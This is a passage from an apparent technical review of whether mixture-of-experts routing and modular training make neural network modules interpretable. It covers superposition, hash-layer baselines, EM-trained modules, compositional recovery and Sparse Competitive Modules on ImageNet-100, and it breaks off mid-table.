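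In the main comparison, the networks had to store 100 equally important features. The ordinary network had 20 hidden dimensions, so it compressed the features into 20 numbers. One of the routed networks had four experts with five dimensions each and used one expert per input. The researchers measured features per dimension by adding up the squared weights, where a fully stored feature contributes about 1, and dividing by the number of dimensions. The ordinary network stored more features than it had dimensions, while the routed networks stayed close to one feature per dimension, the most possible without superposition.

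The score fell further with 10 and 20 experts, but these networks used two and five experts per input, respectively. The formula weights each expert by its use, then divides by the number of active experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the weights both as probabilities of use, which would add up to the number of active experts, and as average routing weights, which would add up to 1. In the second case, the division alone would make the 20-expert network's score five times lower. This ambiguity doesn't affect the four-expert network, which is the only one of the three with a one-hot choice.

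The experts had less superposition, but they rebuilt their inputs less accurately than the ordinary network at every level of sparsity. Their loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher because superposition let the ordinary network store more features. Consistent with the arithmetic above, the experts were less crowded at equal total size largely because they stored fewer features. The gap in loss narrowed as the number of experts grew.

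In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, and counted the features that each expert stored without superposition. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had none, 387 had one and 152 had two or more. The average was 0.7 features per expert, out of a possible ten. When the researchers set the router's initial weights so that each expert started with its own set of features, the number of experts with none fell to 335 and the average rose to 1.0. Part of the specialisation therefore came from the initial weights the researchers chose.

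Even an expert with one cleanly stored feature would be hard to label. In the networks with an ordinary random start, such experts received 67 per cent of the inputs in which their feature appeared alone, but only 18 per cent of those in which it appeared with other features. They received 9.6 per cent of inputs overall. Someone who named an expert after its feature and expected it to receive mixed inputs containing that feature would usually be wrong.

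The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean stored without superposition, which is a weaker condition than each neuron responding to only one concept. Suppose feature A sets two neurons to (1, 1) and feature B sets them to (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. In language models, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that classifiers reading a single neuron often detected a concept almost perfectly when the neuron was inside an expert, but did much worse when it was in a comparable ordinary network.

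In principle, enough experts can remove superposition altogether. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features, ten of them active at a time, it would need about 17 trillion experts. Each expert would be simple, but the router would now do most of the work of recognising the input.

### Two groupings with the same scores

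Suppose that an image collection has eight equally common classes and a network has four modules. One router groups the classes by meaning, and another groups them at random:

| Module | Grouped by meaning | Grouped at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | dogs, cats | dogs, tulips |
| B | cars, lorries | cats, lorries |
| C | roses, tulips | roses, chairs |
| D | chairs, tables | cars, tables |

Both routers make one-hot choices, so their per-input entropy is zero. Both use each module for a quarter of the images, so their usage entropy is 2 bits. The mutual information between class and module is also 2 bits, because the class always determines the module. There are 105 ways to divide eight classes into four pairs, and all get these scores. A person could describe the modules on the left as handling pets, vehicles, flowers and furniture, but there is no comparable description for those on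 the right.

The entropy objective therefore cannot select the readable grouping, and the task loss may not favour it either. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the learned router in a language model with a fixed table that assigns every token in the vocabulary to one of 64 experts. They trained the models on Reddit discussions and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

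| How the model assigns tokens | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| No experts | 24.90 |
| Learned router (Switch Transformer) | 23.65 |
| Fixed random table | 23.22 |
| Similar tokens to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Similar tokens to different experts | 23.17 |

Grouping similar tokens, which should produce the most readable experts, gave the worst result of any model with experts in this comparison. Roller and colleagues suggest that the hard part is distinguishing between similar tokens, which is easier if different experts handle them. Random tables did far better here than random routing did for Muqeeth and colleagues, perhaps because each expert always received the same tokens and could adapt to them. Learned routing won in some other tests, including one with 16 experts in each of five layers, where its perplexity was 23.00 against 23.21.

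More recent experiments also show learned routing slightly ahead. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a perplexity of 33.93 for its best learned router of one type and 35.03 for a version with frozen random vectors, which was trained only once. The frozen router still sends similar hidden states to similar experts, so its groups are probably less arbitrary than those of a random table. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), training on prediction alone produced no clear match between tasks and experts, with or without load balancing. Training a model to predict well therefore doesn't guarantee readable groups. Adding a loss that rewarded sending each task to its own expert did produce a clear match, with about the same accuracy, so readable groups need not make a model worse.

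Even routing inputs by meaning can leave the modules unreadable. For example, a router could be placed in front of four identical copies of an ordinary image classifier that nobody understands, sending pets to copy A, vehicles to copy B and so on. The routing would be one-hot, balanced and easy to describe, but each copy would be as hard to understand as the original, and none would specialise in anything.

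The router's rule can be opaque too. "Choose the module whose vector best matches the hidden state" is an exact rule, but it explains little if nobody can interpret the hidden state. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports that similar inputs consistently activate similar experts in the models it examined, but that in some models dissimilar inputs can also activate the same experts. It concludes that understanding what experts specialise in is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. An expert may also cover several unrelated topics, which *RouterInterp* calls superposed specialisation.

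### Five requirements for a readable module

These counterexamples suggest what an experiment would have to show. Each measurement needs a baseline, because modules without any meaningful role can still score well:

| Requirement | Measure | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive choices | Per-input entropy, with usage entropy to rule out collapse | The same network trained without an entropy penalty |
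| Coherent inputs | Mutual information between the module and categories that people recognise | Random groups of the same sizes |
| Describable contents | How well a written description predicts the module's behaviour on new inputs | The same procedure on a module with random weights |
| Causal need and sufficiency | Accuracy after sending a module's inputs elsewhere, or sending it suitable inputs from other modules | The same swaps in a network with fixed random groups |
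| Stability | Similarity between modules from separate training runs | The same comparison between random modules |

Measured coherence depends on the choice of categories. In the eight-class example, we can replace the classes with four broader categories, which are pets, vehicles, flowers and furniture. The mutual information between category and module is then 2 bits for the grouping by meaning and 1 bit for the random grouping. The average over all 105 possible groupings is 1.14 bits, so a score of 1.1 would be no better than chance.

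Categories based on class labels can also miss groups that people could easily describe. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained experts to reproduce simple drawings without using class labels. One expert specialised in long, straight objects such as pencils, and another took both faces and cats. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in networks without routers. They divided the neurons into groups and compared each with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Their groups were reliably more coherent than the random ones in the visual features they responded to, but not in the classes.

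A description of a module has to cover what the module computes as well as which inputs it receives. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* suggests testing a description by writing a replacement module from it, inserting the replacement, and checking whether the network still works. The post allows further training after the swap, which could repair a faulty replacement and hide errors in the description. Automatic descriptions also need a random baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatically generated explanations of the features scored about equally well for both.

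Ablation needs particular care when routing is one-hot. In a network with one routed layer, switching off module A can harm accuracy on dogs but not on cars simply because the router never sent it any cars. The same would happen with the four identical copies, so this result isn't evidence of specialisation. A better test of whether dogs need module A is to send them to module B instead. Accuracy won't change if the modules are identical, but it should fall if module A is a real dog module. To test whether module A is sufficient, the experimenter can force it to process dogs that the router normally sends elsewhere. A general dog module should handle those too.

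Fixed random groups are a useful baseline for these swaps because modules adapt to whatever inputs they receive. A module trained only on dogs and tulips may be irreplaceable for both, even though the pairing is meaningless. Swaps can show that the network needs a module, but the other requirements must be met to show that the module's role makes sense to people.

The claim that a training method produces readable modules is stronger if similar modules appear in different training runs. Without this stability, one network could still be readable, but researchers would have to interpret every new network from scratch and might not succeed. Module numbers are arbitrary, so the experimenter first has to match the modules from different runs. *PRISM* (2026), which trains experts to learn from several existing vision models, uses Hungarian matching, which finds the pairing with the greatest total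 similarity. After matching, the experts showed broadly the same preferences for particular vision models in every run, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

Choosing the best match also raises the similarity expected by chance. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared language-model experts from two runs. They listed the 20 tokens that each expert promoted most, then found the expert with the most similar list among the 1,024 in the other run. The average overlap was 0.15 in one design, or about five shared tokens. If the lists were drawn at random from the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the best of 1,024 pairs would usually share at least one token, for an overlap of about 0.03. The observed overlap is therefore about five times the chance level. Ternovtsii and Bilak use a chance level of 0.0003, which would make it 500 times, but that is the expected overlap for a single random pair.

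## Do small networks with learned routers find the known parts of a task?

Nobody knows the correct way to divide the work in an ordinary dataset, so it is hard to check whether a module has a meaningful role. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks from parts they choose, such as a rotation and a scaling, and check whether each module has learned one of the parts. Small networks have learned one part per module on very simple tasks, but they become less reliable as the number of parts grows. Success also depends on how much a single module could learn alone and on which combinations of parts appear in training.

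### Two transformations, two modules

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, trained a router with neither an entropy penalty nor load balancing. They treated the correct module for each training example as a hidden fact and estimated it by expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between guessing hidden facts and improving the model on the basis of the guesses. Every example starts with a random module, and training then repeats two steps:

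1. For a batch of examples, the router samples several candidate modules, and the network runs them. Each example moves to the candidate with the highest value of p(y|x,a) · p(a|x), unless its current module does better. The first factor is the probability that module a gives to the correct output y, and the second is the router's weight for that module.
2. Several gradient steps train each module on the examples assigned to it and train the router to predict the assignments.

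Suppose the router gives module A a weight of 0.7 and module B a weight of 0.3, but the correct output has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.6 under B. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.07 for A and 0.18 for B, so the example moves to B. The second step then trains B on the example and raises the router's weight for B on similar inputs.

This procedure needs no gradient through the hard choice because it compares the modules' actual outputs. In the earlier example where the gradient estimate favoured the worse module, EM would compute squared errors of 1 for module A and 4 for module B. With equal router weights, it would keep A.

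The router also becomes decisive without an entropy penalty, because it learns to predict a single module for each example. However, the objective doesn't reward using the modules evenly. Kirsch and colleagues argue that a collapsed network fits the data worse, so training avoids collapse if it takes enough gradient steps between reassignments (they used 15 in their language experiments). An early mistake can still persist, because if the router's weight for the better module has fallen to 0.001, a batch of ten samples will include that module only about 1 per cent of the time.

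The test task had two equally common clusters of inputs. For one cluster, the correct output was a fixed rotation of the input. For the other, it was the input with each coordinate multiplied by its own fixed factor. The network had one layer with two modules and used one module per input. The loss and the per-input entropy quickly fell to zero, while the usage entropy settled near 1 bit, the maximum for two modules. One module had learned the rotation and the other the scaling.

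These modules are about as easy to read as modules can be, since each is a single matrix that a person could recognise. The task also made the correct division almost unavoidable, because it had as many modules as transformations and a linear module can't perform both. The router must also have been able to identify the cluster from the input alone, or the loss could not have reached zero.

### What "interpretable contexts" rests on

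The abstract of *Modular Networks* makes a broader claim, that modules "specialize in interpretable contexts". This comes from an experiment on Penn Treebank, a collection of 0.9 million words of English text with a vocabulary of 10,000. The network was recurrent, which means that it read one word at a time and updated a hidden state after each. A router chose which modules computed the update, and each module had only eight neurons. The researchers compared EM with REINFORCE and with noisy top-k, the mixture-of-experts router of Shazeer and colleagues. The test perplexities after 50,000 training steps were:

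| Training method | 1 of 5 modules | 1 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EM | 236.8 | 229.7 | 236.3 | 246.5 |
| REINFORCE | 240.5 | 240.8 | 267.6 | 274.1 |
| Noisy top-k | 338.3 | 422.6 | – | – |

A perplexity of 230 means that the network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 230 equally likely words. Networks that always used the same modules scored 247.4 with one module and 241.3 with three. Choosing one module out of 15 beat running three fixed ones, with a third of the module computation. But the 15 modules hold five times as many weights as the three, so the improvement may come from the extra weights and doesn't show that the division is meaningful. The comparison with REINFORCE also favors EM, because REINFORCE ran without the balancing penalty that earlier work had used to prevent collapse.

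The evidence for interpretability is a table of example phrases for three of the 15 modules, with ten phrases each. Eight of module 1's phrases contain a number, and the other two are "be substantially less" and "debt from the". Eight of module 3's phrases include the start of a new sentence. All ten of module 14's phrases contain "the", and Kirsch and colleagues point out that this signals that a noun or adjective will follow.

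The patterns are easy to describe, but each centres on one very common vocabulary entry: the placeholder for numbers, the marker for a new sentence, and "the". The fixed random table that Roller and colleagues used in place of a router would also send every "the" to the same module, and that module's phrases would show an equally tidy pattern. To show that the learned router does better, the researchers would have needed to compare all 15 modules with those of a random table. The phrases also show only which words reach a module, not what it does with them.

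Another experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network had five layers with ten modules each and ran two per layer. It fitted the training pictures better than a network with two fixed modules per layer, but it didn't classify new pictures any better. Kirsch and colleagues found that the router had overfitted to specific features of the training pictures, and that a more restricted, convolutional router considerably reduced the overfitting. When a router overfits in this way, its choices are a poor guide to what the modules do, even if every choice is one-hot.

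### More rules, less specialisation

The rotation and scaling task had only two parts, but in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with between 2 and 32 parts, which they call rules. In the simplest version, each example has two random numbers, x_1 and x_2, and a label c for the rule. The correct answer is α_c x_1 + β_c x_2. For instance, rule 1 might be x_1 + x_2 and rule 2 might be 2x_1 − x_2. Other versions use sequences in which each item has its own rule. The rule determines which other items to look up and combine, or how to update a running state.

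There were always as many modules as rules, and the researchers compared four kinds of network with roughly the same total number of parameters:

| Network | What sets the weights of the modules |
| --- | --- |
| Monolithic | Nothing, because there is only one large module |
| Modular | A learned function of the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A learned function of the rule label alone |
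| GT-Modular | The researchers, who give each rule its own module |

GT stands for "ground truth". The difference between GT-Modular and the two networks with learned weights measures how much worse a network does when it has to discover the division itself.

Mittal and colleagues measured collapse and specialisation separately. One of their collapse scores is 1 − R · min p(m), where R is the number of rules and min p(m) is the share of the work done by the least-used module. One of their specialisation scores is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rule and module. Zero is the best value for both. With four equally common rules, the scores work out as follows:

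| How the network divides the rules | Collapse score | Specialisation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| Modules chosen at random | 0 | 1 |
| Two rules share a module, and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module does everything | 1 | 1 |

They also measured how far the routing was from a one-to-one pairing of rules and modules, and whether module use changed to match when some rules became more common than others.

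GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons and learned faster, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. Modular usually beat the monolithic network, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. The learned divisions were better than random on the specialisation scores but far from perfect, and both collapse and specialisation got worse as rules were added. Modular-op did only slightly better than Modular, even though its router received only the rule label and just had to send each label to a different module.

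Mittal and colleagues prove that, with enough capacity, Modular-op and Modular can represent everything that GT-Modular can, so a lack of expressive power doesn't explain this failure. Training doesn't find GT-Modular's solution, and a small example suggests why. Suppose the two rules are x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2. Module A could output 2x_1 under both rules, while module B outputs 2x_2 under the first and −2x_2 under the second. The average of the two outputs is then always correct, although neither module computes either rule.

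A one-hot penalty would rule out that blend but still allow other wrong divisions. Module A could handle every example in which x_1 is positive and module B the rest, with each module learning both rules. The network would make no errors. Its router's choices would be one-hot and balanced but would not indicate which rule applied, as with the earlier router that separated bright photographs from dark ones. This is possible because every module receives the rule label and can have enough capacity for more than one rule.

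Neither experiment tested a softmax router with a penalty on per-input entropy. Kirsch and colleagues measured that entropy but did not penalise it. Mittal and colleagues averaged the modules' outputs and trained on the task loss alone. They left hard choices and balancing penalties to future work, and said that hard choices might make collapse worse. They also used generic, untuned training settings, so better-tuned networks might specialise more.

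### Which combinations of parts a network has to see

Some tasks use several parts at once, so a network never sees any of them alone. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) worked out when a network can still recover the parts. They built a "teacher" network whose modules are sets of weights. Its first-layer weights for each task are the sum of a few modules, each multiplied by a task-specific number. A "student" network of the same design has to learn both the modules and the numbers from each task's inputs and outputs alone.

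This is closer to averaging parameters than to one-hot routing. The student also has an advantage over most routers because its examples are grouped by task, so it can use all of a task's examples to find one mixture.

The first condition is that every module appears in at least one training task. If training uses only modules 1 and 2 out of three, the student gets no information about module 3, so it can't perform a task that needs it.

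The modules must also be connected through shared tasks. In an example from Schug and colleagues, each task combines two of six modules. Suppose training covers only the pairs 1+2, 2+3, 4+5 and 5+6. Every module appears, but no task links the first three modules to the last three, so a student with perfect training results can still fail on 1+6. Adding 3+4 connects the two groups, and the student can then perform any combination.

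The connection matters because the order of the neurons inside a module is arbitrary. Take a small network with one input x and two hidden neurons, which outputs max(0, w_1x) + max(0, w_2x). In the table, the student has learned module 2 with its two neurons swapped:

| | Teacher | Student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of module 1 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Weights of module 2 | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Output of module 1 alone at x = 1 | 3 | 3 |
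| Output of module 2 alone at x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights when the two modules are added | 1, 1 | 5, −3 |
| Output of the combination at x = 1 | 2 | 5 |

The swap makes no difference for any value of x when each module is used alone, but the combination is wrong. A training task that used both modules would have exposed the error.

The last condition is that the student has no surplus capacity. If the student has at least as many modules as there are training tasks, it can use one module per task without learning what the tasks share. In the six-module example, five modules would be enough to memorise the five training pairs.

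Extra neurons can cause a similar problem even when the number of modules is right. Suppose the teacher has one hidden neuron and three modules, whose contributions to that neuron for some input are a, b and c. Training covers the combinations 1+2 and 2+3. A student with three hidden neurons can arrange its weights so that its output for all three modules together is

max(0, a + b) + max(0, b + c) − max(0, b)

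When module 1 or module 3 is absent (a = 0 or c = 0), two of the terms cancel and the student's output is exactly right. But when all three modules are present with a = 2, b = −3 and c = 2, the teacher's output is max(0, 1) = 1, while the student's is 0.

When these conditions and some technical ones hold, a student that fits its training tasks perfectly can perform every combination. The number of training tasks it needs grows linearly with the number of modules, although the number of combinations grows exponentially. In the six-module example, 15 tasks are enough, with three random mixtures of each of the five pairs. The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each task.

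Even then, Schug and colleagues prove only that the student's modules are linear combinations of the teacher's, not that they match one for one. If the teacher's modules are P and Q, the student's could be P + Q and P − Q. The student can still perform every task, because half the sum of its modules is P and half their difference is Q, but someone reading either module would find a mixture of two parts. Schug and colleagues leave the interpretability of the modules to future research.

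A one-hot choice would remove this ambiguity when each task uses only one part. A student that had to perform each task with a single module could not use P + Q and P − Q, because neither does what P does. If there were as many modules as parts, a perfect fit on every task would force each module to behave like one part. But if the tasks combine parts, a one-hot student needs a separate module for every combination, which means 15 modules for all the pairs of six parts.

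In experiments, the students learned modules much closer to the teacher's when the training tasks were connected. A little surplus capacity helped them learn. But when tasks only switched modules on or off, students recovered the modules noticeably less well once they had more than eight times as many hidden neurons as the teacher and twice as many modules. When every training task used just one module, the students did badly on new combinations, as the theory predicts. The same pattern appeared in two simple games, in which an agent had to infer its preferences or goals from demonstrations. The modular networks did better on new combinations than two non-modular methods, but lost more performance when a part was missing from training.

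### Recovering a function without recovering its parts

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, analyse a softmax router that keeps the K highest-scoring of k experts. They ask how accurately someone could recover the experts from n noisy examples. The difficulty is that similar experts that are active together can have errors that partly cancel in the blend. With two or more active experts, the guaranteed error is therefore proportional to

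Δ^(−(2K−2)) · √(log n / n)

where Δ measures how different the two most similar experts are. Halving Δ multiplies this bound by 64 when four experts are active and by 4 when two are. With one active expert, the bound doesn't depend on Δ at all.

This seems to strongly support one-hot choices, but it concerns only the function that the selected expert computes on the inputs it receives. With one expert active, that function is the average correct output for each input. Recovering it means predicting well, and different ways of dividing the inputs between experts can give the same predictions. For example, if the true function is |x| and both experts can compute |x| everywhere, the predictions are the same whether the router switches between them at 0 or at 3. Nguyen and colleagues note that recovering every expert as a whole requires further conditions, including that each expert handles enough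 of the inputs. They also assume that the number of experts is known and that the model fits the data as well as possible, which ordinary training may not achieve.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) takes a similar theoretical approach to reasoning in language models. It gives sufficient conditions for recovering the skills and the mechanisms that route information between them, up to relabeling.

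Such solutions can exist without gradient training reaching them. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) proves that networks that generate the weights of other networks can be modular. It does not prove that training makes them modular, though its experiments suggest that it does. Schug and colleagues likewise do not guarantee that training will find the modular solution, even where it is the best one.

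*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* analyzes training in a simplified model with separate stages. At the start, some neurons happen to line up with one cluster's task better than other neurons do. In the first stage, these neurons partly learn that task while the rest make no progress. The router then learns to send each cluster to the experts that have partly learned its task. Finally, the experts start again from new initial weights and learn their tasks without interference from the other clusters. Because of this restart, the proof doesn't cover the usual practice of training the router and the experts together throughout.

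### Separate wiring and scarce neurons

Designers can also separate modules physically instead of relying on a router. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether this makes the modules specialise. Their network had two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, and each received an image of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. This task splits in two because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

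The researchers varied p, the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that the network actually had. They measured how separate the wiring was with a standard score, which for this design is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

It ranges from 0 for fully connected modules to 0.5 for unconnected ones. They measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a small classifier to read each digit from each module's activity, switched off a module to see which digit became harder to identify, and checked how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed.

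All three measures gave broadly the same result. The modules specialised only weakly, even when Q was above 0.4, which is considered very modular. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, far more than are needed to carry a single bit. Specialisation rose sharply only when very few connections remained.

Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one helped to predict the other. It was stronger when the two modules received letters from separate sets, because learning one set was less useful for the other. The modules specialised less when both received both images, which is closer to a routed layer where any module could process any input. In that setup, specialisation depended mainly on module size, and it occurred when a single module was too small to recognise both digits.

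*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) likewise found that separate inputs help. The network had to learn a bell-shaped function of two numbers, which depends on the sum of their squares. Each number went to its own block of neurons, and each block learned to compute the square of its number, scaled and shifted by constants.

The effect of module size is consistent with the results on surplus capacity and the example with two rules. When a module can do the whole task, little in training pushes it to do only part of it. Small modules are more likely to specialize in one job, but they are also more prone to superposition, which can make their neurons harder to read.

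Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changed while the network processed an input. Modules with many connections between them became less specialised as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy images, their specialisation kept falling as they exchanged more information. If only one digit had appeared so far, the module waiting for the other digit began to specialise in the visible one. A label such as "the module for the left digit" could therefore stop being accurate within a few steps.

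## What does one-module-per-input training do to an image classifier?

For image classifiers, researchers check whether the modules match categories that people already use, such as dogs and vehicles, rather than parts built into the task. Rossigneux and Haroun ran one of the closest tests of one-hot selection with both entropy terms, using a method called Sparse Competitive Modules (SCM). One module handles each image with little or no loss of accuracy, and which module is used is far more informative about the image's class than in an unmodified network. It is less clear that the network needs each module for particular classes, and Rossigneux and Haroun did not examine what the modules compute.

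### Modules that compete on activation strength

The main experiments use ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection of photographs. A small convolutional network turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers. These pass through three layers of 512 neurons, called fc1, fc2 and fc3, and a final layer picks the class. In the standard set-up, SCM divides fc2 into four modules of about 128 neurons each and treats every photograph as follows:

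1. The layer computes the activations of all 512 neurons.
2. For each module, the network computes the length of its list of activations (the square root of the sum of their squares), which Rossigneux and Haroun call its energy.
3. A softmax turns the four energies into weights, and the module with the largest weight wins.
4. The network sets the losing modules' activations to zero and passes on the winner's.

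Suppose one module has the activations 3 and 4 and another has 1 and 2. Their energies are 5 and about 2.24, so at a temperature of 1 their softmax weights are 0.94 and 0.06.

The loss has the two-entropy form given earlier, with λ = 0.1. Class labels enter only through the classification loss, which trains the winning module alone. The researchers also trained a version with a learned router as a baseline. Both versions differ from the recipe examined here:

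| | One-hot parameter selection | SCM | Learned-router baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the scores | A separate trained router | The modules' own activations | A separate trained router |
| What the network selects | A complete parameter set | A group of neurons | A group of neurons |
| Training pressure on the choice | Entropy penalties | Both entropy terms | Load balancing |

Selecting a group of neurons also selects parameters, because each neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights. However, the modules overlap in most of the reported SCM results. The Gaussian ring places neurons on a circle and gives each one partial membership of nearby modules, so a neuron halfway between two equally wide modules belongs half to each. Training adjusts the modules' widths but keeps their total fixed. When one module is selected, its neighbours' border neurons stay partly on, whereas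 Mehta assumes that everything else is off when arguing for readable corners.

Training can also easily reduce the per-input entropy by enlarging all the activations, which increases the energies. Energies of 5 and 4.5 produce weights of 0.62 and 0.38, while energies of 50 and 45 produce 0.99 and 0.01. The choice then looks decisive even though the modules are no more different from each other.

*Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (2025) applies a similar selection rule to language models to close the gap between a router's decision and the experts' actual abilities. The paper reports preliminary tests that removed the routers from existing models and ranked the experts by the size of their activations. There was no single point inside the experts where activation size best reflected ability. A large activation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an expert is suited to the input, and the model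 has to learn to connect the two.

### How much the module reveals about the class

With four modules in fc2, the average results on ImageNet-100 were:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information between class and module (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 58.77 | 0.036 |
| Clustered | 57.67 | 0.049 |
| SCM | 57.84 | 0.649 |

Rossigneux and Haroun divided the unmodified network's neurons into blocks and counted the block with the highest energy as the chosen module. The clustered network follows *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which trains a network to concentrate its connections within preset groups of neurons. The clustered network's low score fits Béna and Goodman's finding that moderately separate wiring produces little specialisation.

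SCM's accuracy was 0.93 points below the unmodified network's, which is not much more than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.38 points). On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, SCM scored slightly higher than the unmodified network, 48.94 per cent against 47.76, but both scores varied by more than two points. SCM also lost no accuracy on average when the researchers repeated the ImageNet experiment with two random selections of 100 classes.

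With four modules, the mutual information between class and module can be at most ln 4 = 1.386 nats, so SCM's 0.649 nats is 47 per cent of the maximum. If the network uses the modules equally, knowing the class leaves 0.74 nats of uncertainty about the module, about as much as if every class were split evenly between two modules. Calling one of them the "dog module" would then be misleading, because many dog images would go to other modules.

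The unmodified network is an easy baseline to beat, because nothing in its training gives the blocks different roles. The learned router, a harder baseline, applies a single matrix and a softmax to the layer's activations and keeps only the top module. The table compares this router with SCM for different numbers of modules. The last column, which follows from the definition of mutual information, converts the uncertainty about the module that remains once the class is known into the number of equally used modules that would give the same uncertainty.

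| Modules | Method | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information (nats) | Share of maximum | Modules per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Learned router | 57.6 | 0.50 | 36% | 2.0 |
| 4 | SCM | 57.9 | 0.64 | 46% | 2.1 |
| 8 | Learned router | 55.5 | 0.78 | 38% | 3.0 |
| 8 | SCM | 57.8 | 0.89 | 43% | 3.2 |
| 16 | Learned router | 51.0 | 0.90 | 33% | 5.8 |
| 16 | SCM | 56.8 | 1.30 | 47% | 4.2 |

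The learned router's mutual information rises with the number of modules mainly because the maximum possible value rises. With four or eight modules, the router concentrates each class about as much as SCM does, and has lower mutual information only because it uses the modules less evenly. With four modules, its usage entropy corresponds to 3.25 equally used modules, compared with 3.97 for SCM.

The learned router had balancing penalties but no penalty on per-input entropy, yet with four modules its choices were about as closely related to the classes as SCM's. This comparison bears on whether the entropy penalty matters, but Rossigneux and Haroun report no SCM run without the entropy terms, so we can't tell from this experiment how much those terms contribute. SCM's choices are one-hot because the network always keeps only one module, and they are spread almost evenly across the modules,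 so SCM meets the requirement of decisive choices without collapse.

The learned router's accuracy drops by 6.6 points when the number of modules increases from four to 16, while SCM's drops by about one point. Smaller modules can't fully explain the difference, because SCM's modules also shrink, from about 128 neurons to 32. The blocked gradient described earlier may be responsible. The paper describes switching off the losing modules but doesn't mention any method, such as scaling the winner's output, that would let the classification loss train the router. A better-trained router might lose less accuracy.

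SCM reduces accuracy only modestly, so it is also unclear how much of the layer the task needs. Training a plain network with only 128 neurons in fc2 would show whether one module is enough. If that network also reached 58 per cent accuracy, training would put little pressure on the four modules to divide the work, as the surplus-capacity experiments in the previous section suggest.

Mutual information can be much higher in stronger networks. With four modules in ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, SCM reached 1.117 nats in fc2, or 81 per cent of the maximum, and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. For ResNet-18, the published figures are 1.065 nats and an accuracy of 76.88 per cent, against 76.12 for the unmodified version. But in an earlier draft, Rossigneux and Haroun reported 0.55 nats for ResNet-18 and an accuracy of 69.1 per cent, against 70.1 for the unmodified version. The result for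 this network evidently depends on details of the set-up.

### Modules that work alone

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a control network with the same entropy terms but kept all the modules on during training. Which module had the highest energy still depended on the image's class. But when the researchers ran only that module at test time, the network no longer classified reliably, because each module had come to depend on the others. A record of which module had the highest energy would therefore look meaningful in this network too, even though no module could classify images reliably on its own.

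SCM's modules do work alone on the photographs they win, because training never lets them rely on each other. They don't combine well, however. The researchers tried routing in different layers, with one run for each arrangement:

| Routed layers | Unmodified accuracy (%) | SCM accuracy, one module on (%) | SCM accuracy, all modules on (%) | Mutual information (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
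| fc1 | 58.80 | 57.16 | 46.98 | 0.41 |
| fc2 | 57.92 | 58.06 | 53.54 | 0.50 |
| fc3 | 58.80 | 59.12 | 55.90 | 0.66 |
| fc2 and fc3 | 58.12 | 59.42 | 36.24 | 0.62 and 0.31 |

Routing in fc1 lowered accuracy by 1.64 points according to these figures, although the paper's text gives the loss as 3.04. Rossigneux and Haroun argue that early features are useful for many classes, so forcing a choice between modules removes shared computation. Later layers represent something closer to the class itself, so the choice of module there is more informative and reduces accuracy less. The small accuracy gains in the other rows could be due to chance, since each comes from a single run. Routing both layers gave the highest accuracy, but the information in fc3 was less than half what it was when only fc3 was routed.

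The effect of depth also appears with learned routers. Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability*, added a layer of four experts to ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-100, with two experts active per picture. Early in the network, the router sorted pictures by their dominant colours. One expert gave its highest average weights to oranges, roses, apples, sweet peppers and sunflowers. In the last position, the top five classes for each expert were:

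| Expert | Classes with the largest routing weights |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | mountain, dolphin, shark, sea, whale |
| 2 | leopard, forest, porcupine, tiger, mushroom |
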